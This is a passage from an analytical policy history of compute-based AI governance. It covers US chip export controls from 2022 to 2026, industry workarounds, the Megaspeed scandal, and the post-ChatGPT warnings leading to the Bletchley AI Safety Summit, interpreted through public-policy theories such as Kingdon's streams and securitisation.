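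Matheny recommended controlling the equipment that makes the chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced more than 90 per cent of it. One set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, cost $120 million and was too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Another CSET paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), largely agreed, but added that controls on chips could work if controls on equipment came first, because otherwise the target country would build its own factories. A series of studies by Saif Khan and others at CSET mapped the supply chain in detail. A memo of December 2019 identified points where the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking, and a later paper proposed that they jointly control advanced chips as well as equipment.

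Ben Buchanan, also at Georgetown, gave officials a simple way to think about AI in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020). The paper presents modern AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, in which machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article for *Foreign Affairs* the same summer, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and treated computing power as "a boring commodity."

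In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called the scaling laws the turning point. GPT-3, released in May 2020, was further evidence. He joined the White House in 2021 believing that computing power was central to AI, though he could not yet prove it. His account may be colored by hindsight, but the 2020 article confirms that he held this view at the time.

### The four properties

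Sastry and colleagues later gave the fullest account of why compute suits regulation, listing four of its properties. They worked at universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, a company that such regulation would affect.

- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 leading AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and large training runs take place in data centres that can cover several football fields.
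- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It relies on the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of the processors in question.

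The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates data and algorithms low or medium on each, and finds researchers' skill especially hard to quantify.

By the early 2020s, nobody could have trained the most capable models in the garage McGinnis had imagined, but running them took far less hardware. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy of a finished model, so a government that finds every large data centre can still lose track of a model once someone publishes or steals it. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its computers are doing. To learn that, a government needs the owner to keep records and share them, which puts privacy and trade secrets at risk. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest leaving small-scale computing unregulated, and they warn that controls could concentrate power in a few hands.

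### Compute and its rivals under Kingdon's tests

Governments could have tried to control the other ingredients of AI, license the people who build it, or stop the research. The table rates each option on Kingdon's five tests as things stood before October 2022. The ratings are judgements, and those on public acquiescence are the least certain because few voters had heard of any of these ideas.

| Lever | Technical feasibility | Fit with specialists' values | Tolerable cost | Public acquiescence | Receptive politicians |
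|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling compute | Good for equipment and large clusters | Fair; some feared losing the American lead in chips | Fair; the main cost falls on exporters | Likely | Yes, because of rivalry with China |
| Controlling data | Poor; files are easy to copy | Mixed; researchers share data | Moderate | Likely for personal or military data | Some, for sensitive data |
| Controlling algorithms | Poor; hard to define and easy to copy | Poor; researchers publish openly | High for software firms and universities | Unclear | Some, for narrow uses |
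| Licensing researchers | Poor; skill is hard to measure | Poor; conflicts with academic freedom | High; talent would leave | Unclear | Few |
| Research moratorium | Poor; no agreed line between permitted and banned work | Poor | Very high | Unclear | Almost none |

The US government did try to control algorithms. A January 2020 rule required American companies to get a licence before selling certain AI software for satellite imagery abroad (Bown 2020). The rule was narrow, which fits what Matheny had argued in his letter a year earlier. He wrote that nobody could define general AI software clearly enough for a control list, so careful researchers would share too little and unscrupulous ones would exploit the ambiguity. He made an exception for specific products with dangerous uses. His doubts also fit an earlier case, in which the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access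 to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Restrictions on researchers faced legal and cultural obstacles as well as problems of measurement. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) considered extending to AI the doctrine that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone produces it. They found that many legal experts would think this unconstitutional and that researchers used to publishing openly would resist. Few scientists would volunteer to have their papers screened. Matheny raised a more practical objection, that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants and some would leave if controls extended to researchers.

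Restricting chip exports was expensive. Intel had lost hundreds of millions of dollars when it could not supply the Chinese supercomputer, and a wider ban would cost exporters far more. But those costs fell on a few companies, and officials who worried about China had a reason to impose controls whatever they thought about AI catastrophe. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the case for chip controls rested first on uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and did not depend on AGI. In Cohen, March and Olsen's terms, the controls were a solution attached to a problem that officials already wanted to solve. People who feared an AI catastrophe therefore gained a policy lever without having to persuade the government that they were right.

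The options in the table are also less separate than they look. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, lists pauses, licensing regimes and controls on AI inputs as different kinds of proposal, but a pause or a licence needs a rule about which projects it covers, and training compute can provide one. Joy's call in 2000 to halt AGI research had no such rule, whereas a later advocate could ask for a halt to training above a stated number of operations.

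### Whether the solution came before the window

If Kingdon's framework applies here, the solution was ready before politicians wanted it. To avoid hindsight bias, the evidence has to be a dated document that specifies what government would control and who would have to comply.

Such documents exist for export controls. In a letter of January 2019, Matheny named the equipment, the producing countries and the agency that would act. Flynn's paper followed in February 2020. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and finished its work in 2021, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm MassPoint. Both Matheny and the commission were advising the government directly, so none of this depends on someone later rediscovering an obscure paper.

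The October 2022 rule restricted chips and equipment together, although Matheny had advised against chip controls and Flynn had wanted equipment controls first. CSET's view of chip controls changed during 2020 and 2021, so the proposal was still unsettled less than two years before the government adopted a version of it. Not all experts agreed with Hwang and Buchanan about the importance of compute. In 2022 CSET's *AI and Compute* returned to OpenAI's figures and concluded that the growth in computing power was unsustainable and that progress could not rely exclusively on more of it for another decade.

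In March 2021, Fischer and colleagues ranked ten existing federal powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security, which makes their ranking a better check against hindsight. Export controls came third, behind research funding and limits on foreign investment. That forecast was correct but easy, because the government already applied such controls to parts of the chip industry. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, came eighth, and they found it "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply it to AI. In October 2023, President Biden used that law to make developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that the 2021 list did not include.

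The framework's prediction holds for controls on chipmaking equipment and, with some revision, for controls on chips, but it has less support for the reporting duty. By 2022 researchers had a unit and a formula for measuring computing power, and evidence that the measurement was meaningful. Hwang, Matheny and Flynn had all written about controlling hardware, but none had proposed a number of operations above which a developer must report to the government.

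## Chip export controls, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring a licence to sell China the chips used to train large AI models, and said it would normally refuse to grant one. Several officials behind the rule expected AI to become far more powerful, but they justified it by citing China's weapons and surveillance. Officials have since tightened the controls, relaxed them and bargained with them for reasons that had little to do with AI catastrophe.

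### From a research centre to the White House

The first Trump administration supplied the legal tools. In 2019 it put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. Suppliers got round this by shipping goods from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration stopped TSMC in Taiwan from supplying Huawei by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American tools or know-how. Chris McGuire, then a researcher at the National Security Commission on AI, said he and others realised that the United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and the regulatory means to use it. He is quoted in The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025.

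The analysts who had proposed using that chokepoint soon joined the government. By 2021 Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, was working in the Biden White House, as were McGuire and three CSET authors, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra. Khan, who had mapped the supply chain at CSET, helped design the controls. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect because he secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The group first planned controls on chipmaking equipment, as Matheny had recommended in 2019, and then added chips. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a research institute that later had a part in the 2023 order on reporting.

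One episode resembles the garbage can model, in which people find problems for solutions they already have. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, national security adviser Jake Sullivan asked why the US government should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The government used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022, about eight months before using it against China's AI industry.

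President Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022. His officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's next and most powerful chip, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island in response. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment." Later that month the Commerce Department privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H100 or its predecessor, the A100. The same official denied that the controls were a response to the missiles, and the dates support this, since Biden had approved the controls months earlier. The crisis affected the timing of a proposal that was already complete, as Kingdon's framework would predict.

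### What the rule covered

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect in stages over two weeks, with the chip controls starting on 21 October. The bureau skipped the public comment period that usually comes before a rule takes effect. It later said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

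That month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the policy in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* as four interlocking chokeholds, which denied China advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for making them and the parts for building that equipment. Each restriction closed off a way around another. If the government had blocked only Nvidia's chips, Chinese customers would have bought from Chinese chip designers, who could have used the revenue to catch up.

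Earlier controls had tried to keep chips from the Chinese military while allowing civilian sales. When the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying military supercomputer centres in 2015, shell companies bought the processors for them. The 2022 rule therefore applied to the whole country, including American companies' data centres there.

### How a chip is caught

The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it reached two limits. The limit on calculation used a measure that the bureau later named total processing performance (TPP):

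TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Many AI chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. The bureau set the limit at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. It also set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. This second limit was meant to spare consumer products, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a chip in a games console works mostly alone.

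Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Its TPP was still 4,992, but it needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits. Nvidia also made the H800, a similar version of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

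The bureau closed this gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. It also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The new rule caught data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Without the density threshold, a manufacturer could have cut a banned design into smaller chips and sold more of them. An A100 divided into three would give chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, far below the 4,800 threshold, but their density would still be about 6.0.

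The bureau also set a band below these limits, in which companies could sell chips to China after notifying it and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. The band covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which put it just outside the band, so Nvidia did not even have to notify the bureau.

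The table shows how both rules apply to four chips, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Neither the H20 nor the H200 was on sale in 2022, so their results under the 2022 rule are hypothetical.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
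| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

Nvidia had reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory. The chip reads data from memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

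Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a "cut line" to enable AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day," according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. But the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. One former official told The Wire China that during the 2023 revision of the controls, Raimondo's own department had privately proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused.

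### Revisions and workarounds

Nvidia's redesigns were legal, but the bureau also had to deal with smuggling and with Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, though the bureau expected to approve sales to most of them. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

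China's chipmakers found their own ways around the rules. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to stop China from making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. SMIC had used older lithography machines, building up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. According to the later CSIS guide, SMIC had also built a bridge with an overhead track to carry silicon wafers between an advanced factory, which was restricted, and an older one, which was not.

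In December 2024, the bureau warned suppliers against serving a factory with a physical link, such as a bridge, to an advanced one. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment from other countries, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. The memory restriction covered only memory sold separately, so the H20, which has such memory built in, remained legal.

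Buchanan told ChinaTalk that with hindsight he would have used performance density in 2022 and restricted memory sooner. He considered enforcement the best objection to the policy, because the bureau was chronically short of money, but he believed the government could fix that.

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts long periods of stable policy between bursts of change. The 2022 rule fits as a burst, since it replaced decades of largely market-driven chip policy. The next two years fit less well, because the same bureau revised the rule about once a year, usually in response to a specific workaround.

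### The diffusion framework and model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an arms embargo remained cut off. Most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, unless their data centre operators qualified for separate authorisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought parts of the framework were less dramatic than they looked, because most of the world's AI computing capacity was already in the United States. It still expected the caps to limit large clusters in the middle tier and to encourage companies to build at home.

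The framework also restricted exports of model weights, the trained values of a model's parameters, if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times the total for Chinchilla. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, and chip controls cannot recover a stolen model. The restriction on weights addressed this weakness, but it did not apply to published weights.

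Of all the export measures, the control on weights came closest to addressing catastrophic risk directly. It applied to the most capable models themselves, regardless of destination, and securing weights protects against theft by terrorist groups as well as by China. But it was part of a rule of more than 200 pages that Nvidia and many others opposed for commercial reasons. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wanted American companies to supply the world and called for the rule's repeal in May 2025. Five days later, just before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

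### Selling permission

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December the president announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Under rules issued in January 2026, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and a company could send China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

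The H200 has more than three times the total processing performance at which the 2023 rule required a licence. The limit stayed in force, but officials now decided case by case on sales they would previously have refused. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Khan had made a similar objection in 2025, when Trump was considering a weakened version of a newer chip. He said Chinese buyers could make up for the lower performance by buying more chips, so unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy.

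The evidence about this reversal favours Baumgartner and Jones. Under Biden the National Security Council had coordinated the controls, and both parties in Congress saw them as a security measure. In 2025 the White House closed the council's technology directorate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. Decisions moved to a few people around the president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could put his case to Trump in person. The policy image also changed, from a security measure to a bargaining tool that officials had good reason to trade away. In May the administration restricted exports of chip design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and in July it lifted the restriction when China resumed some sales.

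### Megaspeed and the defence bill

Chips continued to reach China illegally. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case, which would be the largest export control violation in American history. But a case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, attracted the most attention.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it the same month. The case became a scandal seventeen months later, after reports that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect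 of spying for China. He has said he does not believe he ever gave her confidential information.

The Commerce Department acted within days, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 against Chinese AI companies using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The department also put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The bureau had described the problem of foreign data centres in its 2023 rule, three years before the scandal, and had asked cloud companies to comment on possible regulations.

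Megaspeed fits the looser definition of a focusing event better than Birkland's. The scandal was sudden and revealed a possible harm, but officials had known about the suspected diversion since 2024, long before the public learned of it. It also drew attention to China's access to chips and to Nvidia's conduct, which did not obviously help people worried about loss of control over AI.

Huang answered questions from members of two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December. Afterwards Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, appeared the next day. Meeks said Huang had named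 Teter as the person in charge of compliance, but Teter said it "really wasn't him" (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

Congress may soon write some of the controls into law. In July 2026 legislators moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one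 every year for more than half a century. A president would find it harder to trade away a statute than a rule his own officials can rewrite.

### Whether officials feared China or powerful AI

Rivalry with China best explains whom the rule restricted. Companies in the United States and Britain were training most of the leading models in 2022, and the rule did not limit what they could train. Officials mainly worried about an AI catastrophe would have wanted some control over those companies too, or at least information from them. The bureau's stated reasons all concerned what China might do with the chips, such as designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speeding up military decisions and monitoring its citizens. The 2023 revision did express concern about "frontier AI" models, but the concern was that they could improve Chinese weapons and military planning.

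Buchanan and his colleagues had already concluded from the scaling laws that computing power mattered most in AI, which helps explain why the policy targeted chips. Sullivan gave the policy its best-known justification in September 2022, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. That is a reason to care about very powerful AI as an advantage to secure, not as something that might escape anyone's control.

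Some of the officials probably had both concerns. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a history of the controls in *WIRED*, notes that Matheny had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. But it also reports that leading members of the administration became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, by which time the rule was already in force. Buchanan's statement that the case for the controls did not depend on AGI also suggests that AGI was not the main concern, but he was describing how officials justified the controls. People choose public justifications partly to persuade, so his statement does not rule out other private motives.

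Others doubt the military justification. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, called it "a nice lie" that people in Washington tell themselves, and said the real aim was economic competition. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the case against selling H200s depends on superintelligence arriving soon, and that AI progress had levelled off. Progress since then has refuted the claim that it had levelled off. The claim that the case depends on superintelligence conflicts with Buchanan's account, because a chip can help design missiles whether or not superintelligence is near.

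The controls are therefore a clear case of a solution joined to a different problem, the rivalry with China.

### Whether the security argument crowds out safety

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether they gained from this. The case against it draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when a speaker with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that people would normally reject. The valued thing is usually the nation, but Buzan and Wæver used the term "macrosecuritisation" for cases where it is something larger.

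Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked in his 2023 doctoral thesis why states so often fail to treat threats to humanity as shared dangers. He put much of the blame on rivalry between great powers. Leaders can present a technology as a danger to everyone, which calls for joint restraint, or as a danger in the hands of an enemy, which calls for getting ahead. When rivalry is intense, the second description tends to win. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the Soviet Union and other states, but the two countries did not trust each other enough to agree, and an arms race followed. Applied to AI, the theory implies that chip controls would lead officials to see Chinese AI as the danger and make them less willing to restrain American developers or negotiate with China.

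The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022 an early, general concern with preventing misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern with China. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with slowing down. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals.

The opposing view is that controls give developers and governments more time to work on safety. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they fall further behind, and American developers can then delay a model for safety tests without losing their lead. A government also has fewer companies to watch while it works out what rules it needs. This argument holds only if the controls slow China down and somebody uses the extra time for safety.

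Evidence is mixed on how much the controls slowed Chinese AI development. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips for about a year, and Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told legislators in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed, so it still relied heavily on imports. The controls probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but nobody can say with confidence how many months of delay this caused.

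There is less evidence that anyone used the time for safety. Buchanan agrees that a lead in computing only gives a country more time, and he thinks a country that wastes that time gets "zero points." But he has in mind using it to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American companies had no duty to slow down, and they kept competing with each other regardless of what happened in China.

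Sears's theory does not fit the whole record either. No government had a plan to protect humanity from AI in 2022, so the controls did not displace one. A strong version of the theory also would not have predicted two later events. In 2023 the same White House ordered American developers to report their largest training runs, and in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

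The official case for the controls rested on national advantage, so in 2025 a president who saw more advantage in a trade deal could relax them without having to rebut arguments about the danger to humanity. Rescinding the diffusion framework also ended the control on model weights, though David Sacks's complaint was about lost chip sales. People worried about catastrophe had little say in either decision.

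## ChatGPT, the open letters and the first safety summit, 2022–2023

On 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip controls, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. Within a year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States had each announced a government institute to test such models. By then millions of people had used the technology themselves and some of its inventors had begun to warn about it, though no AI disaster had happened.

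### From a chatbot to Bletchley Park

Developers had been able to use GPT-3, a close ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, since 2020, but few people outside the field had seen it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release. EU legislators had been working on an AI law since 2021, but the chatbot's popularity still surprised them, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

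Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2015, published another. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also proposed dedicated regulators, outside audits and the tracking of large stocks of computing power. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had helped develop the methods behind modern AI. No laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest prize with Bengio, left Google to speak about the dangers. He said he had once thought machines more capable than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

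On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. When a senator asked how to decide which models needed a licence, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to define, though he would prefer one based on what a model could do. Senators still found the risk of human extinction hard to discuss. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs.

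Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement contained no proposal, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without agreeing to stop anything. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticise such warnings, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement to the European Parliament that September.

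The White House responded in July with voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to let outsiders take part in the testing, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available, and set no penalty for breaking them. President Biden issued his reporting order at the end of October.

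Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane counts it among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, along with the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD. Hawes and Hall (2023) point out in *After the Summit* that the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or a failure of control. The declaration did not mention extinction and created no rules. Delegates seem to have been fairly calm about the models of the day, which they regarded as "relatively easily controlled", according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

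Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute the week before, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one on the summit's first day. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Both institutes could evaluate models, but neither could demand access to a model or keep one off the market. Evaluation required people whom governments had not employed before. In June, the British department responsible for AI had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models. By the end of October, its taskforce had researchers with 150 years of experience between them. It had also hired OpenAI's Jade Leung, one of the researchers who had ranked federal powers over AI in 2021.

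### A demonstration without a disaster

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, call the launch of ChatGPT a focusing event. The launch fits Kingdon's original sense of the term, which Birkland considers too broad, but it meets only some of Birkland's own criteria.

ChatGPT's launch was sudden and rare, since software hardly ever gains 100 million users in two months. The public and policymakers learned of it together, perhaps more completely than they do with most disasters, because a senator could try the chatbot at home and see the same thing as any voter. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was also a public demonstration, but people could only watch it.

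ChatGPT does not meet the criterion of place, because it had users all over the world and no identifiable community of victims. The criterion of harm is harder to apply, because the launch revealed some possible harms, such as students cheating and criminals writing more convincing emails, but not a catastrophic one. To conclude from a fluent chatbot that AI could cause human extinction, people also needed an argument about how fast models would improve and whether anyone could control them. By Birkland's definition, ChatGPT was therefore a focusing event for fraud and cheating at most. For catastrophic risk, it was a demonstration of capability that made an old argument easier to believe once somebody credible put it forward.

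After ChatGPT's launch, AI received more news coverage, and the mix of people speaking about it changed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, and the share of labels for warnings roughly tripled. Labels for leaders and for people making statements also became more common. Two readers then checked 400 sentences about danger by hand. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase concerned fraud and abuse, but vague references to the threat from AI also about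 doubled.

The study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, because its second half ends on 31 May 2023 and so includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, found that reporting on generative AI peaked in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and again in May. It attributes the later surges to advances in the technology, but the warnings may also have contributed, since Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement all came in May.

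Who was speaking mattered. In 2016, critics had dismissed the worry by appealing to expert consensus and blaming celebrities, but that did not work against Hinton and Bengio, or against the chief executives of the companies building the models. Academics were also prominent in Sweden, where parties usually lead debate. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 and politicians 14.

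### Britain between March and November

Britain offers a rough test of whether ChatGPT or the warnings mattered more, because its government set out an AI policy four months after ChatGPT's release and before most of the warnings. The white paper of 29 March 2023 gave existing regulators five general principles to apply. It proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law. It cited existential risk from general AI as an example of a high-impact but low-probability risk. The government also asked for views on whether measuring compute could help it govern foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. Officials therefore already knew about both ChatGPT and compute when they chose light regulation.

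The change came over the next seven months. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce, partly to help Britain build and adopt its own foundation models. In late May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and their statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. In June he announced the summit. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce. Under him it concentrated on testing models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government had funded the taskforce before settling on the problem it would address, roughly as the garbage can model predicts.

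Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to the power of ideas. In this account, policymakers perceived a crisis and changed their approach in response to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung treats the ability to set the agenda on digital technology as a distinct kind of power. The dates fit this explanation, since the government's language changed after the warnings rather than after ChatGPT's release.

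In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, told people not to lose sleep over it, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate" something that nobody yet fully understood. His government had acquired staff, a budget, an international forum and a new account of the danger, but companies had no more legal duties than they had in March.

Sunak's reassurance also fits poorly with the version of Kingdon's framework in which a problem opens a policy window only if politicians could lose their seats over it. A prime minister who feared the voters on this subject is unlikely to have told them not to worry. His own ambitions are a better explanation. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on the AI Act, and a summit gave it a role in AI policy that no other country had yet claimed. That places the window in the politics stream, while the scientists' warnings explain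 why the summit was on this subject.

### Less change in Brussels

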